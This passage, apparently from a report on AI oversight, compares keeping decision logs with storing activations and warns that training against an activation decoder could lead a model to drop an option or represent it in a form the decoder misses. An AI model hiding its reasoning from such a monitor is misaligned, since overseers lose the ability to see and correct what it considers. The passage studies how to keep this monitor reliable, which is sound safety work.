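Logs are also cheaper to keep than activations. They contain only candidates, scores and decisions, while saving every activation of a large model would take a great deal of storage. Overseers could instead recompute the activations from saved inputs, but they would have to pay to run the model again.

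Using the decoder during training could make the test unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever the decoder detects a certain option, the model may stop considering that option or learn to represent it in a form the decoder misses. In both cases, the decoder would not detect the option. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the decoder out of training and remeasuring its errors whenever the model changes.
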